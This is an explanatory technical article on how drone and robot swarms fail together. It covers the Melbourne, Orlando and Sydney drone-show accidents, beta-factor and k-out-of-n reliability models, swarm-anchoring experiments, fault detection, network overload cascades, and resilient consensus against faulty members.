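Several automatic protections activated. A drone that crossed the geofence, a virtual boundary around the show, was supposed to turn back, and to stop its motors if it stayed outside. At least 11 drones crossed the geofence. Others tried to return to the launch site or land in the water below them. When one drone flew away, the copilot took control of it and switched off its motors.

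These measures suit a single faulty drone. If a drone's autopilot failed, the emergency procedure was to send that drone home and, if this failed, to fly it back by hand. The pilot had never had more than one such failure at a time and now had about ten. Ordering the whole fleet to return at once would probably have caused many collisions, since the drones could not avoid one another. As with the Navy boats that idled together in May 2025, a fallback that worked for one vehicle did not work for a group.

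The operator's formula for the width of the exclusion zone, which kept the public away, assumed that the wind would stay within the drones' limit. Strong wind therefore made the zone too narrow to contain the drones, as well as making them harder to control. The investigators calculated that the conditions required a width of more than 100 metres. The operator's rules required 70 metres, and the pilot had set between 47 and 54. Nobody was hurt.

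#### Two pilots, one of them out of practice

The operator's manual required two pilots for a show of this size. The company's operations manager had recently left, and the pilot had taken over that job, including contact with the client. The copilot was the company's chief remote pilot, who had flown one show in the previous six months and was not approved to command one. The copilot outranked the pilot in the company, which reversed the usual balance of authority, and kept saying that conditions were suitable.

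A boat's mast was also in the way, so the pilot had to move the show. The pilot had never done this before and, with a colleague helping by phone, spent 18 of the last 30 minutes on a task that takes a practised pilot about five. The change raised the show to 126 metres, above its permitted maximum of 120. The harbour authority had allowed a 15-minute closure and refused to reschedule it, and the operator's new chief executive had come to watch.

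Five weeks earlier, the company had added an option to its wind plan: sending up a single drone to test conditions at show height. But the plan was attached to the event paperwork, and the checklists the pilots used did not mention the option. The pilot told investigators they had not known about it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau thought it highly likely that a test drone would have met the same wind as the fleet, in which case the company might have lost one drone instead of 427.

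### Orlando, December 2024

The sky was clear at Lake Eola in Orlando and the wind at a nearby airport was 6 knots, so the weather was not the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes an arrangement much like Melbourne's. The operator, Sky Elements, laid out 500 Uvify IFO drones of about a kilogram each on a small peninsula. The company's computers sent the drones their flight data over Wi-Fi, and a pilot supervised from a ground station.

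Shortly before the show, about five drones did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 drones on the network with about five minutes to go. They then restarted the whole fleet. Every drone showed green except two, which they removed, and the countdown began.

The layers did not rise evenly. As the drones lit up and moved towards the first picture, they collided and some fell. One flew towards the audience and hit the boy less than a minute after it took off. According to FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), that drone climbed to about 138 feet, reached up to 66 miles per hour after an impact, crossed the geofence and was travelling at about 45 miles per hour when it hit him. He needed open-heart surgery.

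The NTSB first reported that nobody had sent the drones the file with their final flight paths, and local coverage such as FOX 35's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control* put this in the headline. The NTSB's final report, published in September 2026, traces the cause to an earlier error. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), an Orlando radio station's account of the findings, says that the pilot had placed the centre of the show about 5 metres from its correct position, so the software gave drones the wrong paths and they crossed during take-off. The heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, and together these errors moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones.

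A green light in this system evidently meant that a drone was ready to fly its plan, not that the plan fitted the site. A drone can confirm that it has received a file and has a good satellite fix even when the file puts the show in the wrong place. More checks of the same kind on each drone would not have caught that error.

The geofence did not detect the mistake either, because the same rotation had moved the fence closer to the audience. The pilot's laptop also still used a 5-metre buffer between the show and the fence, although Sky Elements had reduced it to 1 metre twelve days earlier. A wider buffer lets a drone stray further before the fence acts.

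Even if the fence is correctly placed, a drone that crosses it keeps moving as it falls. In March 2025 one of 540 drones of the same model left its formation at Durham in England. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025), vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's estimate of its height, and it climbed to 196 metres. The fence cut its motors, and it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the area the operator had kept clear. Neither WDBO nor FOX 35 reports whether the fence cut the motors in Orlando. If a drone loses power 20 metres up while moving sideways at 45 miles per hour, it travels about another 40 metres before it lands, ignoring air resistance. A buffer of 1 metre or 5 makes little difference at that range, so the crowd's safety depends mainly on its distance from the drones.

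After the collisions, the pilot let the show continue. He told investigators that pausing it and recovering drones in mid-air would have been more dangerous, and the remaining drones finished the show and landed without trouble. His choice was defensible because drones on planned paths are at least predictable. But the show was still 18 metres too close to the crowd, so any other drone that strayed would have had less distance to travel before reaching people.

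The pilot had worked about 300 shows in three years. The NTSB gave the probable cause as his failure to place the show's centre over the launch site. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify the critical settings, which is the more useful finding for designers of such systems. The pilot told investigators that "maybe another 5–10 minutes of pushback" and one more run through the checklist would have made the difference.

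### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose each of 20 vehicles has a 0.01 probability of failing on a mission, and the failures are independent. The probability that all 20 fail is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is effectively zero. If a shared fault, such as a wrong setting, can also stop all of them with probability 0.001, the probability of losing the whole fleet rises to about 0.001. Making each vehicle ten times as reliable would reduce the independent part to 10⁻⁶⁰, but the total would still be about 0.001.

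Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model for this, which came out of nuclear safety work in the 1970s. It takes the probability p that one unit fails and splits it in two. A fraction β of it comes from causes that disable every unit together, and the rest is independent. For n units,

P(all fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 and the independent part is 0.009. For 20 vehicles, the independent term is 0.009²⁰, or about 10⁻⁴¹, so the total is effectively equal to the shared part, 0.001.

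β does not change the average loss, which is 0.2 vehicles per mission for a fleet of twenty with p = 0.01. If β is 0, vehicles are nearly always lost one at a time. If β is 1, no vehicles are lost in 99 missions out of 100, and all twenty are lost in the other. An operator who tracks only the average failure rate cannot distinguish these two fleets until one of them loses every vehicle in a single mission.

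This also affects how much evidence a good safety record provides. The Melbourne pilot had flown more than 30 shows without incident, and the company had never cancelled one for wind. Thirty shows of 500 drones would be 15,000 drone flights, which provide a lot of evidence about motors and batteries but only 30 trials of anything the whole fleet shares. By a standard rule of thumb, n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 shows. Even 300 clean shows, roughly the Orlando pilot's experience, would only lower that limit to 1%.

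The model is crude. It assumes that a shared fault disables either the whole group or none of it, but the Melbourne show lost 427 of its 500 drones, and the Orlando show lost control of 43 by FOX 35's count. The preliminary report's figures for Orlando drones recovered or believed to be in the lake add up to 48. More elaborate versions of the model add parameters for faults that disable only part of a group. The model also leaves out cascades. The wind in Melbourne was a common cause, but some drones went down because others fell on them, and the investigators did not separate the two causes.

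A larger problem is that a fleet's β changes with the wind. Wind adds nothing to β on a calm night, but at more than twice the wind limit, one drone's failure is very good evidence that the others are about to fail too. Using 0.001 in the formula for Melbourne would have meant averaging over many evenings, but the crew needed an estimate for that particular evening.

A test drone is useful because it is exposed to the same wind as the fleet and can fail without endangering the other drones. It would have helped much less in Orlando, where the drones hit one another, because a drone flying alone cannot reveal that problem. Detecting a wrong centre point requires a check that does not rely on the same coordinates, such as measuring the launch grid with a separate receiver. A second pilot who reads the coordinates off the same laptop will catch a typing error but may well miss a bad measurement.

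If the boats run the same mission software, buying them from three makers lowers β only for engines and hulls, because they still share the program, the mission plan and the weather.

### Sydney in 2026, and what has changed

Another large show failed on 25 May 2026, at the Vivid Sydney festival. Clarke (2026), in *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions*, reports that 89 of up to 1,000 drones came down in the water around Cockle Bay. Skymagic, the British operator, said a change in the radio frequency the drones used during take-off made some of their positions unreliable, and those drones began fail-safe landings. Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video* quotes the company as saying its pilots immediately stopped the rest in the air, checked they were stable and brought them home.

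If that account is right, the shared fault affected only part of the fleet, and a stop command worked because the other drones could still hold position. The company said no drone had crossed the safety boundary, although a harbour worker heard drones smash onto a concrete marina. Both could be true if the marina was inside the boundary. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau said it was gathering information.

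The operators in Melbourne and Orlando have made similar changes. The Australian Traffic Network now uses two fully approved pilots at every show, tests the wind with a single drone and requires the crew to decide at several points in the launch sequence whether to continue. The last change addresses the Melbourne failure, in which the show continued with a quarter of the fleet out of position. Sky Elements told FOX 35 that it now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, independent verification of the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. Locking the settings should prevent a repeat of the problem with the out-of-date laptop, but it will not correct settings that were wrong when they were locked.

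Regulators in both countries control these shows through individual permissions. In Australia, a person needs specific approval to fly more than one drone at a time, and the approval for Melbourne required the operator to follow its own manuals. The approval itself did not require a second pilot, and neither it nor the manuals required training in working as a crew, which airline pilots must have. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) again allows Sky Elements to fly several drones per pilot at night. Individual permissions let a regulator set conditions for each company, but they leave much of the detail to manuals, and the Melbourne crew did not follow the height and distance requirements in theirs.

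Damoda told the Australian investigators that a wind alert was technically possible and that it was considering one, but it had not committed to adding one when they published their report in July 2025. Shows have meanwhile become much larger. *How a spectacular aerial show by China-US team brought Chinese drone tech* (Li, October 2026) reported that Damoda and Sky Elements had flown 10,183 drones over Texas in a single display.

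## Robot experiments in which one partly broken member holds back the group

In many research swarms, each robot steers by the robots around it, so one that partly fails but keeps sending signals can hold back the group. A light-show drone, by contrast, follows its own timed path whatever its neighbours do, so a faulty one can harm the others only by hitting them. Engineers long expected swarms to be robust because no single robot is essential and the rest can carry on when a few break down. Laboratory work largely supports this for robots that fail completely.

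### Six ways for one robot to fail

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, observed that papers on swarms often claimed robustness but seldom backed the claim with analysis. They applied failure mode and effect analysis, a standard engineering method that lists the ways a part can fail and the effect of each failure on the whole. Their example was a swarm that finds and surrounds a beacon, as marine robots might surround an oil spill, which they had tested mainly in simulation.

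Each robot in this swarm has a short-range radio and regularly broadcasts an "I am here" message with a list of its neighbours. A robot turns round if it loses contact with a neighbour and few of its remaining neighbours are still in contact with the lost one. These radio links hold the group together, although no robot has a map or a position fix.

The analysis examined how six faults (in the motors, radio, collision sensors, beacon sensor or control software, or a total failure) affected five things the group had to do, such as staying together or moving to the beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the group, nine had a minor effect and six were serious. In all six serious cases, a robot that could no longer travel but stayed in radio contact "anchored" the swarm. Total failure was the least serious fault, because the other robots drove round the failed robot.

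Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that swarms deserve their reputation for fault tolerance, and that much of it comes from the design without extra engineering. One reason they gave was that a fully distributed system has no common point of failure. That is true of a swarm's hardware, but not of shared software or weather. They also tried a rough formula in which a single motor failure defeats the swarm. If each robot had a 10% chance of total failure and a 0.1% chance of motor failure, the most reliable swarm had only three or four robots. They warned readers not to rely on this result, but it raised the possibility that adding robots could make a swarm less reliable.

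### Ten robots and a beacon

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) tested anchoring on ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots. The robots used infrared light instead of radio to stay together. Each one flashed 80 times a second and backed away from anything too close. After 2.5 seconds without avoiding anything, it turned towards the flashes around it, which gave a rough direction for the centre of the group.

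The robots could sense whether the beacon's light was falling on them, but not where it came from. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference moved the whole group towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. The effect required at least five robots.

The researchers then made one or two robots fail during a run. In some trials the robots failed completely, and in others only their motors failed, so they stood still but kept flashing. The researchers ran each kind of trial ten times and measured what they called the self-repair time, which is the time from the failure until the last moving robot had got clear of the failed ones. The baseline is the time the swarm would have taken to leave a failed robot behind if the failure had not slowed the swarm.

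| Fault | Mean time to get clear | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with dead motors, still flashing | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with dead motors, still flashing | 1,279 s | swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

One completely dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, which is too little to distinguish from chance with ten runs of each kind. One robot with dead motors slowed it by about nine minutes, well outside the normal variation between runs. With two such robots, the swarm stopped altogether in four runs out of ten, and in the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

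A robot with dead motors holds back the swarm because of the rule that keeps the group together. A completely dead robot stops flashing, so the others treat it as an obstacle, but one that has lost only its motors keeps flashing and still counts as a member. A healthy neighbour that moves off keeps turning back because it includes the broken robot's flashing in its estimate of the group's centre. The swarm escapes only when the push towards the beacon outweighs this pull, and a healthy robot close by may go on circling the broken one. The flashing doesn't show whether the sender can move, but it isn't false, unlike the corrupted messages that can also disrupt a swarm.

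### When a larger group is less reliable

Engineers often describe a group with members to spare by the k-out-of-n model, in which the group works as long as at least k of its n members do. If each member works with probability p, independently of the rest, the reliability of the group is

R = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of n, so each term is the probability that exactly i of them are working. (In the beta-factor model for the light shows, p was the probability of failing.)

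Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a robot works for an average of eight hours before it fails, a figure from a study that followed 13 robots from three manufacturers for two years. The probability that a robot is still working after time t is then e^(−t/8 h), or 0.61 after four hours. If five working robots are enough, the reliability after four hours is 0.84 for a group of ten and 0.9997 for a group of 20. These figures fit the old claim that a designer can reach any level of reliability by adding robots.

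But five working robots were not always enough. Two robots with dead motors could stop a swarm that still had eight healthy members. Bjerknes and Winfield therefore set k at 90% of n. This change alone doesn't count against large groups. Suppose p is 0.95. For ten robots that need nine, the formula has two terms:

R = 10 × 0.95⁹ × 0.05 + 0.95¹⁰ = 0.315 + 0.599 = 0.914

For 100 robots that need 90 working, R is 0.989. The share of broken robots varies less in a large group, so when the average is 5%, it rarely exceeds 10%. If p is 0.85, the average share is 15%, and the smaller variation makes a large group less likely to stay within the 10% limit. R is then 0.54 for ten robots and 0.10 for a hundred.

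Large swarms end up on the wrong side of that line because they take longer to get clear of a broken robot. In this design the swarm's speed falls with the square root of n, while its width grows with the square root of n. On average the swarm has to travel half its width to leave a broken robot behind, so the time it needs is proportional to n. The trials with one motor failure among ten robots give 879 ÷ 10, or about 88 seconds for each robot in the swarm. More robots can break down during that time, and putting it into the formula as t gives these results:

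| Robots | Time to get clear | p | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.970 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 0.941 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 min | 0.885 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 2 h 27 min | 0.737 | 0.00005 |

The swarm's reliability, R, is the probability that no more than a tenth of its robots break down while it is getting clear of one partly broken robot. Bjerknes and Winfield give a reliability of 0.5 for 40 robots. The average share of robots that break down passes 10% when the swarm has about 35 robots. If the robots' mean time before failure rises to 24 hours, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 grows from 20 robots to 70.

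These figures extrapolate a good deal from ten robots, and Bjerknes and Winfield say that the 90% rule may not hold for larger swarms. The model is pessimistic in treating every breakdown as a motor failure that leaves the signals on, since the eight-hour figure covers breakdowns in general, but it is optimistic in assuming that robots fail independently. The general trend is more credible than the figure of 40. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, found the same trend in simulations of 25 to 60 robots that steer by sight. With the same percentage of robots stuck in place, larger swarms seemed to lose their common direction more easily.

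The argument applies only to teamwork, where the result depends on robots interacting. If each robot can do the job alone and extra robots just speed it up, a broken one reduces the group's output by little more than its own share. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of 96 real robots that worked this way, each at its own station. When one lost the link to a motion sensor in its base, it was out of service for 13 minutes while the rest carried on.

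### How a robot can detect a broken neighbour

Both papers Winfield co-wrote end by calling for something like an immune system, in which robots identify a broken neighbour and isolate it. The simplest detector is a heartbeat signal like the one in Lattice, which works well for dead robots because they stop sending it. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), simulated drones form a picture in the air by claiming places in it, and the claims of destroyed drones expire within a fixed time. The surviving drones could repair the picture even after half the swarm was lost without warning.

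A heartbeat signal doesn't help with the fault that held back the e-pucks, whose flashing was in effect a heartbeat. As Shefi and colleagues point out, a robot that is stuck but still broadcasting may escape detection. PX4's proof-of-life signal has a similar limitation. Yet swarm researchers study the loss of individual members more than any other failure, according to *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026).

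A damaged robot can also report its own condition, as drones do in the design for certification described in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026). But the fault may affect the part that has to report it, so researchers have looked for ways to judge a robot from outside. In *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016), a robot uses an internal model to simulate what its neighbour should be doing and compares that with what the neighbour does. Small differences build up even between a healthy robot and its simulation, so the observer has to keep resetting the model.

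Another approach compares each robot with the rest of the swarm. In *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, seven real robots learned during operation what normal behaviour looked like and reliably detected sensor and motor faults in one another across three different tasks. This needs no model prepared in advance, but O'Keeffe (2024) notes in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* that such methods have difficulty with faults that affect most of the group. In the Melbourne wind, a drone blown off course would have looked increasingly normal compared with its neighbours as they were blown off course too.

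Wear causes a milder version of this problem, because all the robots deteriorate at the same time but at different rates. O'Keeffe's method stores short recordings of each robot's behaviour, compares them with one another and with recordings of known faults, and tries to send a robot for maintenance while it can still drive there. In simulations, swarms of up to 20 robots using this method averaged between 70% and 97% of the performance of robots that never wear out, depending on the test.

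Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, argue that the usual detection methods, which look for permanent damage, are unlikely to catch faults that come and go. They give the example of a GPS signal that occasionally deteriorates among obstacles. Each lapse may end before a slow detector reacts, but the position errors can already have reached other robots.

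#### Pausing to look

A moving robot that relies only on a camera has difficulty detecting a stuck neighbour, because its own movement makes the neighbour appear to move. Shefi and colleagues took a solution from young locusts, which alternate between marching and standing still. In their simulations, each robot stops from time to time to watch its neighbours and classifies any that stay motionless while in view as broken.

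The pauses create a new error, since two healthy robots that pause together each count the other as broken. When robots always avoided robots they suspected, the swarm split into groups that headed in different directions. The researchers got better results by having each robot treat a suspect as broken only half the time, at random. With eight of 40 robots stuck, the swarm then kept nearly as good order as it would have with perfect detection. However, at the settings the team chose, a robot stands still for nearly a third of the time, so a swarm with few or no faults travels more slowly than it would without the pauses.

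#### Tests on real robots in 2025 and 2026

In *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (2025), three robots dug pellets out of a tunnel just wide enough for two, while a fourth, switched off, lay across the middle. The working robots had no information about the fourth and had to detect it by touch. They recorded where along the tunnel they collided, and when the pattern suggested a stationary robot, they pushed it towards the entrance on their way back. In 30 minutes they moved nearly twice as many pellets as robots without this behaviour, which sometimes pushed the switched-off robot further in and made the blockage worse.

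Each method had only three trials, and the researchers had placed the dead robot where it would get in the way. Still, the result suggests that a dead robot is harmless only if the others have room to go around it. The stalled boat in the Navy's July test was an obstacle whether or not its electronics were working.

*SyncSBC* (Raveendra, Mattson and Brown, 2026) describes a method for small robots with one distance sensor each. A neural network on each robot uses that robot's readings to classify what the whole group is doing, such as gathering, circling or spreading out, and the robots exchange messages until they agree. In tests on real robots, the method accurately identified members behaving abnormally. However, the network has to learn the possible group behaviours beforehand, and the robots have to stay in contact.

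A group can also limit the damage without diagnosing the fault. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FLIP*, simulated formations of up to 120 drones in which each drone works out its place by fitting the intended shape to the positions of all the others. The fitting method discards positions that don't match the rest, so a drone that has stopped or strayed no longer influences the formation. The healthy drones held their shape with nearly 10% of the group behaving abnormally. This is close to a direct fix for anchoring, but every drone must receive the others' planned paths, which the e-pucks could not do.

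### From laboratory robots to boats and aircraft

The e-puck swarm moved about 12 centimetres a minute. A boat at 30 knots covers that distance in less than a hundredth of a second. A laboratory robot can bump into a stuck neighbour and back off, or take 15 minutes to get past it, but for a fast boat the first contact may be the accident, so it can't rely on collisions to detect the problem. An aircraft that must keep moving to stay up can't pause to look. A multirotor can hover and watch, but doing so uses some of its battery.

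The effect of a motor failure also depends on the type of vehicle. A multirotor whose motors all stop falls, so it cannot hold the group back. The closest equivalent to the e-puck fault is probably a weak motor or a bad position estimate, which would leave the drone able to communicate but unable to keep its place. Boats are a closer match because they stay afloat when their motors stop. If their radios were still on, the Navy boats that idled in May 2025 were in much the same state as the e-pucks with dead motors.

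Whether a boat in that state would hold the others back depends on the mission software. The e-pucks had no plan and stayed together by attraction alone. Software such as Hivemind, which gave each boat its own sector in the Taiwanese demonstration, is less likely to pull healthy boats towards a broken one. But a broken boat could still delay the mission. If its propeller were fouled, it might keep reporting its task as "executing", and its sector would stay unsearched even though the other boats had time to search it.

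A partly broken vehicle should be easier to detect than a partly broken e-puck was, because autonomous vehicles report their positions and the mission software can compare them with its plan. A boat that makes no progress along its route for several minutes is suspect, regardless of its reported status. The check has to measure progress rather than movement, since a disabled boat drifts.

Flight tests have so far covered parts of the problem. *Aerial Robots Persistent Monitoring and Target Detection* (2025) describes an experiment in which five drones coped with three successive failures, but the test assumed that neighbours detected each failure promptly. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) tests a detection method on recorded flights of 30 flocking drones. In one flight, the method's strongest signal came within about eight seconds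 of a change in independent measures of the flock's shape and motion. In another, among obstacles, it came nearly seven minutes after the first disturbance. The signal is a single figure for the whole flock, so an operator who saw it rise would still have to work out which drone, if any, had failed.

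## How overloaded links and false messages spread through a swarm's network

The flashing that held back the e-pucks was accurate, and the robots could handle the amount of it. Messages can also do harm when the surviving links cannot carry them all, or when their content is wrong. Both problems matter most in swarms whose members act as relays, passing on one another's data, as drones do when some are out of radio range of the ground.

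### When one lost relay overloads the next

Much of the later work on overload builds on a model from 2002 by Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*. In the model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic at each time step by the shortest route. A node can be an internet router, a power station or a drone. Its load L is the number of shortest routes that pass through it, and its capacity C is

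C = (1 + α) L

Here α is a node's spare capacity as a share of its normal load, so a node with α = 0.2 can carry 20% more than usual. When a node fails, its traffic moves to the next-shortest routes. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

Suppose twelve scout drones send video to a ground station, each through the nearest working relay. Relay A carries six streams, B carries four and C carries two. If α is 0.5, A has room for nine streams, B for six and C for three. If C breaks down, its two streams move to B, which is then full but keeps working. If A breaks down instead, its six streams move to B, which now has ten and fails. All twelve streams then move to C, which also fails, so no video reaches the ground, even though only half the streams originally went through A.

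*TANGCO* (2026), a study of how to distribute spare capacity, uses a gentler rule in which a failed node's load is split equally among its working neighbours. This network would still fail under that rule, because B would have seven streams and C five. B has room for only two more streams and C for one, so a controller could keep nine streams running by dropping three of A's. *Capacity-Aware Redistribution Control for Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Networks* (2026) shows when, in general, the surviving nodes can absorb the whole load, and the smallest load that must go unserved if they cannot.

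Spreading the streams evenly across the relays would also have helped. If each relay had normally carried four streams, the two remaining relays could have taken two extra streams each with the same total capacity.

Motter and Lai found the same contrast in simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes. In a network where a few hubs had very many links, removing the busiest node at α = 0.2 shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even at α = 1, which doubles every node's capacity, the network lost more than a fifth of its nodes. Removing a random node usually did little, because most nodes carried little traffic. When every node had exactly three links, no cascade occurred even at α = 0.05.

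When a few high-flying drones with long endurance do the relaying, they carry far more traffic than the rest, so in the Motter-Lai model their loss would do the most damage. Relying on such drones is nonetheless common advice, and *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* recommends it as more robust than a network of equals. The advice can still be right if there are several relays with enough spare capacity. If k equally loaded relays share a lost relay's traffic equally, each needs an α of at least 1/(k − 1), which is 0.5 for three relays and 0.25 for five.

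The next failure may also occur far from the first, as *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) found in a version of the model where links overload instead of nodes. An operator who checks only a lost drone's neighbours could miss the next failure.

#### Simulated swarms and the lack of field data

Several groups have adapted these ideas to uncrewed vehicles. In *Vulnerability Analysis of UAV Swarm Network with Emergency Tasks*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) simulated 60 drones in one square kilometre, with 25 gathering information, 25 relaying it and ten acting on it. When a link failed, its data moved to other links and could overload them. The results may not carry over to a real swarm, because the simulated radios had ranges of only 15 and 30 metres, and drones spread evenly over that area would seldom be within range of one another.

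Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading failure modeling and survivability analysis of weak-communication underwater unmanned swarm networks*, simulated underwater vehicles that drift with the current and communicate by sound. The vehicles could recover after a failure, and the network's survival depended heavily on how long this took. Moderate drift helped by bringing weak links into use. A vehicle's number of links was a poor guide to its importance, so protecting the best-connected vehicles might protect the wrong ones. *Tipping dynamics and critical recovery*, which models faults spreading through a drone swarm like a disease, also found that the recovery rate had a large effect.

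Other work starts from the loss of a relay. Ren and Xing (2026), in *Phased UAV Swarm Mission Reliability Assessment Considering Cascading Failures*, calculate the reliability of a two-phase rescue mission in which a relay malfunction can start a cascade. *INC-SRv6* (2026) simulated 200 drones and switched off up to 40 relays at a time for four seconds, in three waves. Those outages were scheduled rather than caused by overload, so the simulation mainly tests how quickly the network reroutes messages.

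All of these results come from simulation or calculation. There seems to be no public record of a real swarm's network collapsing from overload. The Starlink outage that stopped the Navy's drone boats was a common-cause failure rather than a cascade. Motter and Lai cite a real cascade, the August 1996 blackout in the western United States, but a power grid is a poor guide to a radio network. An overloaded node in their model fails permanently, whereas an overloaded radio usually delays or drops messages and recovers once traffic falls.

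The lasting damage to a drone network is therefore probably smaller than the model predicts. Delays could still cause a different kind of cascade. If heartbeat messages arrive late, the mission software may count a working drone as lost and reassign its task, which adds messages to an already full network.

### One wrong value among five drones

A distributed group often has to agree on a number, such as a speed or the position of a target. The usual method is consensus averaging, in which each vehicle repeatedly replaces its own value with an average of that value and its neighbours' values:

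xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is vehicle i's value at step t, and the weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1. If every vehicle follows the rule and the network stays connected, the values converge.

Suppose five drones, all in contact with one another, have to agree on a height. Four are healthy and start at 88, 100, 102 and 110 metres, an average of 100. The fifth has a fault and sends 200 at every step. If each healthy drone moves to the average of all five reported heights, it will be at (400 + 200) ÷ 5 = 120 metres after one step. Every further step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 200, and after 20 steps the healthy drones are at about 199 metres. They converge on the faulty drone's value because it is the only drone that never adjusts.

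LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced), a simple defence that does not require a vehicle to identify which neighbours are faulty. The designer chooses F, the maximum number of faulty neighbours any vehicle should have to tolerate. At each step, a vehicle takes the neighbours' values above its own and discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest values below its own, then averages the remaining values with its own.

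With F = 1, the drone at 88 metres discards 200 and has no lower value to discard, so it averages 88, 100, 102 and 110 and moves to 100 metres. The other three healthy drones each discard 200 and 88, average the rest and move to 104 metres.

| Step | Ordinary averaging: all four healthy drones | W-MSR: drone that started at 88 m | W-MSR: other three healthy drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 m | 100 m | 104 m |
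| 2 | 136 m | 103 m | 104 m |
| 3 | 148.8 m | 103.75 m | 104 m |
| 10 | 189.3 m | 104.0 m | 104 m |

The group settles on 104 metres instead of the healthy drones' average of 100, because the filter also discards good values. LeBlanc and colleagues prove only that healthy members stay within the range of their own starting values, here 88 to 110. If the faulty drone had kept sending 101, the filter would have let it through and the group would have settled on 101. The rule therefore gives much better protection when the healthy vehicles nearly agree at the start.

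W-MSR can also discard the only correct value. If the drone at 88 metres had the only working sensor, the other drones would still discard its value. A group that uses W-MSR to agree on a height should not use it to decide whether there is an obstacle ahead, because only one drone may be in a position to detect the obstacle.

### The links that the filter needs

If distance or jamming reduces the same five drones to a ring, in the order 88, 100, 102, 110 and the faulty one, each receives messages from only two neighbours. The drones at 100, 102 and 110 each discard both neighbours' values, so they never move. The drone at 88 gradually climbs towards 100. The faulty drone has not drawn any of the others to 200 metres, but the healthy drones will never agree.

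Adding links does not always let a swarm reach agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight nodes in two groups of four. Each node is linked to everyone in its own group and to two members of the other, and at least five nodes would have to fail before the network split. Suppose each group starts with its own shared value, and each node discards up to two values above its own and two below (F = 2). Every node then discards the two values that come from the other group, so the groups never agree, even though no node is faulty.

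The filter works only if enough information passes directly between different parts of the network. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network r-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The ring is not even 2-robust, because when the drones at 88 and 100 form one group and those at 102 and 110 form the other, each of the four has just one neighbour outside its group. A stricter property, (r, s)-robustness, requires the two groups to have between them at least s members with r or more neighbours outside their own group, unless every member of one group meets that condition.

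The requirement depends on where the faulty members are and how they behave:

- If the whole network has at most F faulty members, and each sends the same value to all its neighbours, W-MSR is certain to work if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust.
- If every healthy member may have up to F such neighbours, so that the total may be larger, a (2F + 1)-robust network is sufficient. An (F + 1)-robust network is necessary but may not be enough.
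- If faulty members can send different values to different neighbours, the healthy members must form an (F + 1)-robust network among themselves.

LeBlanc and colleagues call a faulty member "Byzantine" only if it may send different values to different neighbours, while most robotics papers use the word for any robot that departs from its intended behaviour. When each of the five drones is in contact with all the others, the group can tolerate two faulty members that broadcast the same value to everyone, but only one that sends different values to different drones. A shared radio channel makes such inconsistent messages harder to send, because every drone in range receives the same broadcast.

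Five drones can tolerate two faulty members only if every drone receives messages from every other, so losing a single link removes that guarantee. The guarantee for one faulty member still holds if every drone stops receiving messages from one of the others, but not in the ring, where each drone no longer receives messages from two.

A designer can build a larger network from a small group that already meets the (F + 1, F + 1) condition if each new vehicle receives messages from at least 2F + 1 existing members. That is three members to tolerate one faulty vehicle and five to tolerate two. LeBlanc and colleagues show that this works even if newcomers mostly link to members that already have many links, but linking this way creates the hubs that Motter and Lai found so vulnerable to overload. Spreading the links evenly gives the same guarantee against false values and should make a cascade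 less likely.

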